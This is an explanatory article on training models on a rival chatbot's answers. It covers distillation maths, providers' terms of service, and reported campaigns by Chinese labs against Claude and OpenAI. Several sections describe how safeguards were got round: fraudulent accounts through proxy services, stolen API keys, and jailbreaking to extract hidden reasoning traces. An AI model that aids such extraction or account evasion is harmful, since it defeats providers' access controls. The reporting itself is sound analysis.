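# Training on a rival chatbot's answers in breach of its terms of service: is it a serious security concern?

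## How one model is trained on another's answers

In distillation, developers train one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. In unauthorised distillation, a developer sends a rival's chatbot a large number of prompts and trains a competing model on the answers, in breach of the rival's terms of service. American AI companies and US government agencies describe this as a threat to national security. Critics of this view call it a breach of contract, or a common training method with an alarming name. Much of the disagreement is about what passes from teacher to student, which depends on how language models learn.

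### How a language model learns

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine those probabilities for any given text. Training gradually adjusts the weights.

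In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of text from websites, books and computer code. The resulting model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model then learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks, and training adjusts it towards attempts that score well, such as programs that pass their tests.

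Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Others keep the weights on their own servers and offer access, usually for a fee, through an API (application programming interface), which lets software send prompts to the model and receive answers. A prompt and its answer are together called an exchange. The customer gets the text of each exchange but not the model's weights.

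### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Distillation began as a way to shrink models. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. A very large network, or a group of networks whose predictions are averaged, performs well but costs too much to run for many users. The three Google researchers wanted a small network that behaved like the large network or the group.

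Their central observation is that the small probabilities a network gives to wrong answers are informative. A network that sorts images into categories gives some probability to every category, including the incorrect ones. For a picture of a BMW, the probability it gives to "garbage truck" is tiny, but still far larger than the one it gives to "carrot". A student trained on the teacher's whole list of probabilities can learn which things resemble each other, which it couldn't learn from the label "car" alone.

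The network first computes a raw score, or logit, $z_i$ for each possible answer $i$, and then turns the scores into probabilities with a function called the softmax:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose the scores for car, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 4 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005%, and the last two are too small to affect training much. At a temperature of 5, they become about 70%, 21% and 9%. The order is the same, but the last two are now large enough for the student to learn from. Hinton and colleagues called these probabilities "soft targets".

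Training makes a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Theirs is a weighted sum of two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,T^2\,H\big(p^{(T)},\,q^{(T)}\big) + (1-\alpha)\,H\big(y,\,q^{(1)}\big), \qquad H(p,q) = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

$p^{(T)}$ and $q^{(T)}$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature $T$, and $y$ is the correct label. $H$ is the cross-entropy, which for a given $p$ is smallest when $q$ equals $p$. The first part therefore trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities and the second trains it to predict the correct label, with $\alpha$ setting the balance. The corrections from the soft targets shrink in proportion to $1/T^2$, so the factor $T^2$ compensates for this. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a considerably lower weight on the second part. Once trained, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

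"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" describes a test of the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the normal way made 146. The same small network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets, the probabilities it assigned to each digit. In another experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the images used to train the small network. After they corrected a single parameter, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about the shape from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network assigned to images of other digits.

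The loss also applies to language models if one treats each token in the vocabulary as a category and the next token as a choice among them. A company that owns both models can compute it, because it can read the teacher's full list of probabilities at each position. It can also train the student on the teacher's activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, lists this among the common approaches to authorised distillation.

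### Learning from text alone

Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, writes in his newsletter Interconnects that outsiders cannot do distillation in the technical sense through an API, because the API does not expose the necessary information (*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*). He thinks what people now call distillation is better described as training on synthetic data, meaning data that a model has written.

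The loss for this is the ordinary one for next-token training:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log q_\theta\big(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t}\big)$$

Here $D$ is the set of collected exchanges, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the teacher's answer, $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. $q_\theta$ is the probability that the student, with weights $\theta$, assigns to $y_t$ given $x$ and $y_{<t}$. The loss falls as the student assigns more probability to the teacher's tokens. This is supervised fine-tuning, and the formula would be the same if people had written the answers.

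It is also the first formula with $\alpha$ and $T$ both set to 1 and the teacher's list of probabilities replaced by a single 1 for the token that appeared. If the teacher gave 60% to "big" and 35% to "large" and then wrote "big", the student cannot learn from that exchange that "large" was nearly as good and "purple" absurd. An outsider can recover some of this information by sending the same prompt many times and using the frequencies to estimate the probabilities, provided the API picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. But every repeat costs money, and a token with a probability of one in a million will turn up about once in a million tries.

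An outsider who sees only the teacher's text, and not its probabilities, loses more at some tokens than at others. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) points out that, for classifiers, soft targets lose their advantage over plain labels when the teacher is very confident. Long stretches of ordinary text are similarly predictable, since the end of a word or the second half of an equation is close to certain once the beginning is there. The outsider loses most where the teacher had several plausible next tokens. Training on text alone still works, but it is less efficient than matching probabilities.

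A more serious gap is the reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that many current models write before the final answer. Companies typically obscure the full trace from users, according to the Frontier Model Forum, and people who want to copy a model try to extract it. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, has a section on protecting exact traces.

### The steps in practice

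Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, built a small version of the whole process to test defences against it, and the set-up gives a fair picture of how the process works.

1. Choose prompts. Jiang assembled 10,000, of which 3,000 were mathematics problems, 3,000 programming tasks and 4,000 open-ended requests such as creative writing and summaries. The choice largely decides which abilities the student can pick up.
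2. Collect answers. The teacher, Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba that stood in for a closed one, answered each prompt once.
3. Filter them. Jiang simulated a "naive" copier who skips this step. A more careful one would check answers and discard the wrong ones, or ask the same question several times and combine the results.
4. Fine-tune the student. Jiang used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model that could already follow instructions, and passed over the data three times.
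5. Test the result on problems outside the training data.

After training on full answers, the student solved 67.8% of 500 competition mathematics problems and 91.5% of 164 programming problems. When Jiang removed the working from the teacher's answers and left only the results, the mathematics score fell to 31.4%, but the programming score did not fall. A finished program, unlike a bare numerical answer, shows how the problem is solved. Part of the fall in mathematics may instead have occurred because training on bare results also teaches the student to skip its own working. The teacher and student came from the same family of models, and a less closely related pair might behave differently.

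The testing step matters because answers from a particular teacher can unexpectedly make a student worse. Interconnects reports that researchers have seen many such cases, and finding out which data help is a research problem in itself.

### Alpaca, an early example

In March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford University showed how little the text-only method could cost. In *Alpaca*, they fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a pre-trained Meta model with seven billion weights, on answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 series model.

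They began with 175 pairs of instructions and answers that people had written for an earlier project. They showed samples of these to the OpenAI model, asked it to write similar instructions, and then had it answer them. This produced 52,000 distinct instructions with answers for less than $500 in API fees. Fine-tuning took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips and cost less than $100.

Five of the student authors then compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The result surprised its makers, who acknowledged that the evaluation might be limited in scale and diversity. The test instructions covered tasks such as writing emails, posting on social media and using office software, where fluency and good organisation count for a lot. Alpaca also seemed to make up facts more often than text-davinci-003, and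 in one example it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, decades after the capital had moved. Its answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's because text-davinci-003 wrote short ones.

The famous figure of under $600 excludes the largest cost, pre-training, which Meta had already paid for. LLaMA acquired its grasp of language and most of its knowledge during pre-training, and the 52,000 examples mainly taught it to use these to give helpful answers. Modern fine-tuning also uses far more data. For Olmo 3, an American open model, Lambert mentions a 20-billion-token dataset of a kind that developers could build from another model's outputs.

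The Stanford group restricted Alpaca to academic research, partly because OpenAI's terms of use prohibited developing models that compete with OpenAI.

### Other uses of a teacher

A strong model can supply more than answers to imitate. It can grade a student model's answers against a list of criteria, or criticise a chain of reasoning and suggest improvements. It can also compare two answers and pick the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices as preference data, which they use to train a model to give the kind of answer the stronger model picks.

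Developers can also use a rival chatbot's grades as the score in reinforcement learning. Software can score work with a checkable result, such as a program or an equation, but an essay or a plan needs a judge, which can be the rival's chatbot. The Frontier Model Forum describes another method, in which developers train a separate model to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, then adjust the student until the separate model no longer can.

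In reinforcement learning, the student has to produce its own attempts, which takes up most of the computation. According to Interconnects, another model's text cannot replace these attempts, so a developer still needs a great many chips and the engineering to use them. Lambert expects distillation from stronger models to be harder because the best models now depend on reinforcement learning at scale.

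### Ordinary practice and the terms of service

None of this is controversial inside AI companies. A small student is cheaper to run than its teacher, responds faster and may fit on a phone. Companies also distil to adapt models to specialised fields such as the life sciences. A student can overtake its teacher for a time, as Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet did with the larger Claude Opus. Lambert attributes much of that period to good internal distillation from versions of Opus. Lambert also says synthetic data is arguably AI researchers' most useful method for improving models day to day.

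Training on another model's answers is authorised only if that model's provider permits it. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users, forbid them to "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI" and to extract data or outputs automatically. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same two bans. For businesses and API customers, OpenAI's *Services Agreement* of May 2025 repeats the ban on competing models "except for a Permitted Exception". Under an older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms*, such exceptions let customers train models that sort or classify data, as long as they did not distribute or sell them, and fine-tune the models that OpenAI offered for that purpose.

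Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which apply to API customers, bar access "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) have a similar clause for individuals. Its *Usage Policy* is worded more broadly, prohibiting the use of outputs to train any AI model without prior authorisation, and names "model distillation" as an example.

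Anthropic's customer guidance page, *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, begins by prohibiting the use of outputs to train any AI model without written permission. It also allows customers to train tools that do not compete with Anthropic's models, such as programs that summarise text or classify reviews by sentiment, but not general-purpose chatbots. A customer building a small summariser might reasonably be unsure whether they need permission, but the page clearly restricts training a rival chatbot. Anthropic's reasons for the restrictions are that a model trained on Claude's outputs will lack Claude's safety measures and that customers should not use the service to build direct competitors.

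Both companies nevertheless assign ownership of the outputs to the customer. Under its contract with the company, a developer who trains a rival model on the outputs therefore owns them but has agreed not to use them this way.

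## How the practice differs from fraud, jailbreaking and stealing a model

Training on a rival's answers in breach of its terms is only one meaning of "distillation attack". In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of distilling American models. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes the memo's main charge, which covers proxy accounts that evade detection, jailbreaking that exposes "proprietary information", and campaigns that "systematically extract capabilities from American AI models". Axios' report on the same memo, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), added theft in its headline. A developer can do any of these things without doing the others.

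### Five different acts

| Act | Did the provider refuse permission? | Did anyone falsify an identity? | Did the developer obtain hidden information? | Did anyone take the model itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on outputs with permission | No | No | No | No |
| Training on outputs in breach of terms | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Getting access through false identities | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No |
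| Obtaining reasoning the provider meant to hide | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| Copying the weights | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |

Distillation is permitted when a company distils its own model, when a developer distils an open-weight model under a licence that allows it, or when a customer has the provider's written consent to distil a closed model.

Training in breach of terms can look just like ordinary use. A developer may open an account in its own name, pay for every answer and receive only what any customer would receive. It breaches the terms by later using those answers to train a rival model. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nathan Lambert calls this a grey area and says providers have largely left the rule unenforced. Before the recent Chinese cases, Lambert knew of only one prominent time a provider had restricted a company's accounts.

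People use false identities to get access to a model, whatever they want it for. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so a Chinese developer cannot open an honest account even for routine programming. The Chinese labs described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) generally used proxy services, also called transfer stations, which pass on requests through their own accounts. Anthropic says these services create thousands of accounts with false names, fake or stolen payment cards and stolen API keys. Some of their customers aren't trying to train a model. One China-based studio used these services to run a network of fake dating apps on Claude. An American rival could train on Claude's answers without a false identity, so the lack of fraud in an American case may only mean that the company didn't need it.

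Hidden reasoning is different because the provider does not sell it. One way to obtain a withheld reasoning trace is jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do what its provider set it up not to do. In July 2026, Sokhansanj (2026) wrote in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that there was no evidence of distillers getting full non-public reasoning, and that the case would be different if they could. Two months later, Anthropic reported that the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and DeepSeek had recovered Claude's traces despite its controls. The evidence is Anthropic's own, but it is specific, and it removes one of the main reasons for regarding the campaigns as ordinary but unusually heavy use.

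The distinction between hidden and visible reasoning is not always clear. Customers often ask a chatbot to show its working, and the steps in the answer are part of what they pay for. The Frontier Model Forum nevertheless counts requests for step-by-step reasoning on hard scientific problems as a method of adversarial distillation, though it acknowledges that every method it lists also has benign uses.

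Copying the weights would give someone the model itself. They could run it at once, without training a student model, and use abilities that no distiller had thought to ask about. Sokhansanj objects to the phrase "model theft" because distillers don't break into a company's systems to download weights or source code, and the model remains a black box to them. Sokhansanj adds that if every breach of terms counted as theft, the idea would have no limit. The phrase has still reached Congress, where the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill on distillation called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in April 2026.

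### Competing definitions

Almost everyone in this dispute accepts that distillation can be legitimate, but they disagree about what can make it wrong. Kratsios has called its legitimate use a "vital part" of creating open models.

The Frontier Model Forum contrasts "authorized" with "adversarial" distillation. Authorised distillation takes place within a company or under an open model's permissive licence. Adversarial distillation "often" involves covert or indirect access and "often" breaches the developer's terms, but neither is required. The only constant is that "malicious actors" do it, which makes some common cases hard to classify. For example, a startup that openly trains a competing chatbot on GPT's answers has no authorisation, but it may intend no harm beyond winning customers.

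Anthropic gave a more precise definition in September 2026, describing illicit distillation as an "industrial-scale, covert campaign" that takes one model's capabilities and reproduces them in another without permission. Anthropic says fraud "typically" enables such a campaign, but fraud is not part of the definition. The definition covers less than Anthropic's rules prohibit. A graduate student who builds a small general chatbot from a few thousand of Claude's answers, without permission, breaks those rules but is not running a covert, industrial-scale campaign. Anthropic sets no threshold for "industrial-scale", and the campaigns for which it gives totals range from about 400,000 exchanges to more than 151 million.

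Anthropic earlier described illicit distillation more broadly. In a February 2026 post, quoted by Interconnects, it said competitors could use distillation illicitly to acquire powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them. That would cover any rival who distils successfully, even openly and on a modest scale. Lambert calls the passage "clever" because it first presents distillation as normal, then describes an illicit use without mentioning the jailbreaking, hacking or false identities that often come with it. The September definition partly addresses this criticism, since it includes secrecy and Anthropic describes the fraud alongside it.

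That same month, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory calls distillation "legitimate and useful" in AI research, but calls the Chinese companies' use of it "aggressive, malicious, and targeted". It offers no clear test for judging a company from another country. Its list of conduct also mixes proxy services and the extraction of hidden reasoning with bulk purchases of premium subscriptions that teams of developers share. Sharing a subscription may well break a provider's rules, but it is much closer to misusing a paid service than to breaking into one.

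The advisory lists gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot allegedly used for distillation, but that model needs no special access because OpenAI released its weights under a permissive licence. Training on its outputs would be authorised distillation under the Frontier Model Forum's definition. Its inclusion doesn't undermine the agencies' other allegations, but it shows that the number of models on such a list is a poor measure of wrongdoing.

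Lambert would drop the word "distillation" from the charge and call the conduct "jailbreaking or abuse". He worries that technical terms lose their precision once lawmakers use them. He points out that "open source" and "open weight" mean different things, but both have been reduced to "open models" because few people know the difference. He expects "distillation attack" to make the technique look suspect in a similar way, which would hurt the academics and small companies that depend on it. Lambert has a stake in this because he helped build the Olmo models at Ai2, an American research institute, and says they are distilled from a mix of open and closed models. Anthropic has the opposite stake because it sells the answers and competes with the companies that train on them.

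"Jailbreaking or abuse" describes extracting hidden reasoning and using stolen credentials well, but it leaves out the purpose. It also fits the dating-app studio that abused Claude, which was clearly not a lab building a competing model. And people disagree about whether "abuse" covers a company that pays for its own account, trains a rival on the visible answers and jailbreaks nothing. Saying which acts a company committed takes more words than either label, but it avoids both problems.

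### One campaign, two descriptions

The same facts can look different depending on the words used to describe them. According to Anthropic, the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi saved conversations between users and its own MiMo models, replayed them through Claude and kept the results as training data. Xiaomi sent more than 400,000 requests through proxy services, using more than 1,500 accounts, over 20 days in March and April 2026.

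Xiaomi's conduct can accurately be described either as training on chat logs against the terms of service or as an industrial-scale extraction of an American company's capabilities. The first description makes it sound like a dispute between a supplier and a customer, which the supplier can deal with by closing accounts or going to court. The second makes it sound like espionage, so a government response seems natural.

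The descriptions "against the terms of service" and "extraction" both leave out important facts. The first omits the disguised accounts. The second suggests that something left Anthropic's possession, when Claude's weights stayed where they were and Anthropic's own service returned the answers. Neither covers how much Xiaomi's models improved, although a judgement about security depends heavily on that.

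The label "industrial-scale" is less informative than it sounds. Xiaomi's requests come to roughly 270 per account over the 20 days, or about 13 a day, which is unremarkable for a programmer. The scale became visible only when Anthropic connected the accounts. Volume doesn't show purpose either. The dating-app network sent about 2.36 million messages through Claude in two weeks, nearly six times Xiaomi's total. A large number of exchanges makes a campaign more useful to a distiller and therefore potentially more serious, but it does not turn a breach of terms into fraud or theft.

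### Harder cases

The best-known American case is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. On 30 April 2026, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether xAI had ever distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk replied that AI companies generally distil one another and, when the lawyer asked if that meant yes, said "Partly." TechRound, citing Reuters, reports that Musk later called it "standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI". Using another model to check your own is different from training on its answers, and the reported testimony doesn't establish how much of each xAI did.

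If xAI trained its chatbot on OpenAI's outputs without an exception, it did what OpenAI's terms forbid. Musk's reported answers don't mention false accounts, hidden reasoning or the number of exchanges, so the case may not meet Anthropic's definition of illicit distillation. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) notes that the United States had accused China of industrial espionage "for this very practice". The comparison is fair for the training itself, but the accusations against Chinese companies also include fraud and jailbreaking. Still, someone who thinks the breach alone threatens national security must either say the same of xAI or explain why it matters who ends up with the capability. NSA, CISA and FBI also list xAI's Grok models among those that Chinese companies distilled.

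A developer can also train on a rival chatbot's answers without querying it. Anthropic says the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, which had got them from third-party applications and routing services that logged their users' exchanges. A buyer with no Claude account has made no promise to Anthropic and given it no false name. But if only the trainer's own promise counted, any developer could escape the definition by paying someone else to collect the answers. A better test is whether the answers were originally supplied on terms that ruled out this use, and whether the buyer knew. SenseTime was not purely an outside buyer, because it also used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training.

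Anthropic alleges that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no obvious link to it. The service sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax created it to collect exchanges for training. That is plausible, especially since MiniMax makes its own models, but a shell company seeking only to profit from reselling popular American models might offer the same selection. Evidence that the exchanges reached MiniMax's training data would be stronger.

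Training on chatbot answers from the public web is among the most innocent cases. People post these answers on forums, in blogs and in code repositories, and a developer who gathers web pages for pre-training will collect some of them. That developer has not used an account or uncovered anything hidden. It also has not chosen the prompts, so it cannot target a particular ability. If this counted as unauthorised distillation, almost every recent language model would be a product of it. A model may therefore give its name as ChatGPT only because it was trained on such web pages. Using a dataset assembled for training is closer to deliberate distillation. A developer who downloads Alpaca's 52,000 examples, which the Stanford group published for research, knows that an OpenAI model wrote the answers and that they were collected to train another model.

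In other cases the teacher influences the final model only indirectly. Lambert's example is olmOCR, Ai2's tool for converting PDFs into clean text. He describes developers using a GPT model to produce a first batch of examples, then training a small, specialised model on them. They run that model on a large number of documents and train a new language model on the resulting text. Lambert asks whether the new language model is distilled from GPT.

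The tool in *olmOCR* (2025) is a fine-tuned model with seven billion weights. Its makers hoped it would unlock new training data for language models, and Ai2 has used it for that. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), about 5 billion of the 100 billion tokens in the model's midtraining, a stage after the main pre-training, came from scientific PDFs that olmOCR had processed. Scientists wrote those papers. The tool learned from its teacher how to transcribe a page, and Olmo 3 would learn little about how GPT reasons from a faithful transcription. One could still argue that GPT's output helped "develop" a competing model, in the words of OpenAI's terms. But if "distilled" means that one model's capabilities passed to another, the word fits this case badly.

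Inkling, an open-weight model that the American company Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, raises the question of what one model inherits from another. Thinking Machines Lab says it began fine-tuning Inkling on synthetic data from open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This used a small fraction of the computation, while most went into reinforcement learning, in which Inkling made more than 30 million attempts at tasks. Thinking Machines Lab's shorter *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions synthetic data without naming the models that produced it, so someone who read only the card could not trace the connection to Kimi K2.5.

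*Kimi K2.5* (2026) says Moonshot published the trained Kimi K2.5 model so that people could "explore, refine, and deploy" it. The paper also says Moonshot built it on an earlier model, Kimi K2, which the American agencies allege was trained on data from OpenAI's GPT-4o. If so, Inkling may descend from GPT-4o through two Chinese models.

It is unknown how much GPT-4o influenced the later models in that line. The agencies do not say how much GPT-4o data Moonshot used, or at what stage of training. If Moonshot used it only to fine-tune Kimi K2, and built Kimi K2.5 from a version saved before that, the data would not have affected Kimi K2.5. Even if it did, any breach of OpenAI's terms would have been Moonshot's. Thinking Machines had Moonshot's permission, needed no false identity and used a model whose weights anyone could download.

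Treating Inkling as unauthorised distillation would therefore make many developers responsible for how their teacher models were trained, which they often cannot check. Lambert says Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and he fears that rules aimed at Chinese labs' conduct could bar Americans from using the models those labs release.

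## What has been reported about the large campaigns

Almost everything publicly known about large unauthorised distillation campaigns comes from the American companies whose models the distillers queried, mostly Anthropic. US agencies and journalists have added to this, and some Chinese researchers have described the practice in their own papers. These sources leave little doubt that Chinese developers train on American models' answers. The evidence is weaker on how many answers they collected and which models they trained with them.

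### OpenAI and Google

The public dispute began with R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Later that month, David Sacks, the White House's "AI czar", said DeepSeek had used OpenAI's model to train its own, as Nolan (2025) reported in *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'*. According to Interconnects, OpenAI made a more specific accusation, that DeepSeek had jailbroken the API to get hidden reasoning traces.

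OpenAI gave more detail a year later, in a memo dated 12 February 2026 to the House of Representatives' select committee on China. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work (Bloomberg, quoted in Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions, including third-party routers that hid where requests came from. It also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically for distillation. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The News.

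The quoted passages are specific about who did this and how, but don't include the number of exchanges. They also concern DeepSeek's work on a successor to R1. If true, they make it more believable that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models for R1 too, but they don't prove it.

Google reported a campaign against Gemini the same month that Lawfare puts at 100,000 queries. Later campaigns were much larger. According to Anthropic, Alibaba sent Claude more than 100,000 queries in its busiest hour.

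### Anthropic's three disclosures

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000, or under 1%, to DeepSeek, which it listed first.

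Anthropic made its second disclosure in a letter dated 10 June to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, ahead of a hearing on AI. According to a Reuters report carried by Euronext, Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* notes that this was the first time Anthropic had accused one of China's big technology conglomerates.

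In September, Anthropic published much larger figures. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, and said they targeted the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. It also named Moonshot, DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), and described the activities of SenseTime and MiniMax without giving totals for them.

The table lists all of Anthropic's totals. The daily averages are simple divisions of each total by the length of its period.

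| Company | Period | Exchanges | Average per day | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | – | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million | – | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | – | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | 640,000 | June 2026 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | 1.6 million | September 2026 |
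| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 250,000 | September 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 | September 2026 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 | September 2026 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | 20,000 | September 2026 |

The two Alibaba totals overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Even if all 28.8 million fall within the later total, about 122 million remain for the eight weeks after 5 June. That is over 2 million a day, more than three times the earlier rate. Either Alibaba sped up after Anthropic's complaint to the Senate, or Anthropic later identified older traffic it had missed.

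In February, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were probably the work of a small team, with a negligible effect on its next model. That was reasonable then, but DeepSeek sent about 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks of July.

### What the totals count

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much training data a company obtained. A coding agent usually sends a new request after each step, so one programming task can produce dozens of exchanges. Zhipu's total consists largely of requests to tidy up reasoning it had already extracted, and 770,609 exchanges passed through the software it used for this over ten days in June. Moonshot's and DeepSeek's campaigns included requests from their own customers, which the companies passed to Claude without the customers' knowledge. Anthropic says Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the resulting exchanges.

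Lambert estimated from the February figures that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The Olmo 3 fine-tuning dataset, by comparison, has 20 billion. On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Alibaba is unlikely to have trained on nearly all of them, because Lambert says distillers often use many tokens to process and refine existing data and keep only a small amount of high-quality text.

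Other things make the totals too low. They include only traffic that Anthropic noticed and linked to a company, and nothing sent to OpenAI's or Google's models. They also leave out transcripts that developers bought, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes proxy services that sell logs of their customers' requests and the answers to Chinese model makers. Anthropic sees that traffic as coming from the services' ordinary customers, who include students, professors and hobbyists.

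### How Anthropic identified the companies

Anthropic says it attributed all the campaigns with "high confidence". In February it said it had used internet addresses, request metadata (information accompanying the prompt), signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity.

DeepSeek's accounts sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods, and Anthropic says it used metadata to trace them to specific researchers at the lab. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's published product plans, and watched that campaign while it was under way, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model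 within 24 hours.

The quick switch is weak evidence on its own, since programmers who use Claude through a proxy also want the newest model. Matching metadata to named researchers is better evidence, but it mainly shows who sent the requests. Anthropic relies on the content of the requests to show that they were for distillation. One example it gives is a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. A single request like this is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts look like an attempt to build a dataset.

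Anthropic published better evidence of intent in September. Alibaba's software added the same instruction to every request, making Claude write its reasoning between text tags before answering. This would help a program collect the reasoning but would be of little use to most customers. Another lab, which Anthropic does not name in this example, sent over 12,000 requests, each using a different method to extract Claude's reasoning. Most failed, and the lab then used the successful methods in a larger campaign.

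Shared proxy services make it harder to say how much distillation each company did. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In February, Anthropic described one network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic therefore has to sort individual requests as well as accounts, and it hasn't published an estimate of how often it sorts them wrongly.

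The least supported claim is that the companies used the collected answers to train finished models. Anthropic says Alibaba used the transcripts to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it doesn't explain how it knows. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its systems for developing models, and Anthropic might have learned about the training that way. SenseTime used Claude to monitor training, which would have given Anthropic an even more direct view.

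### What outsiders can check, and who benefits

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic holds the logs, and it says it has shared technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud companies and the authorities. When it reported the dating-app network, it published domain names and a network address that any investigator could look up. Its accounts of the individual distillation campaigns include no such details. A few facts can be checked publicly, such as the dates of the free trial of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which was ending when most of Xiaomi's requests to Claude began. Those dates could support Anthropic's account of Xiaomi's motives, but not its count of the requests.

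Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), took a similar view before the September disclosures. In her April 2026 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, she said there was "strong evidence" that Chinese companies were distilling American models, but that public information did not show how significant this was for Chinese AI development. Toner sat on OpenAI's board until 2023 and has no obvious reason to exaggerate Anthropic's case. But her evidence for the campaigns comes from disclosures by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so her testimony is an expert reading of the companies' claims, not separate confirmation. OpenAI and Anthropic do support each other on one point, since each named DeepSeek from records of its own services.

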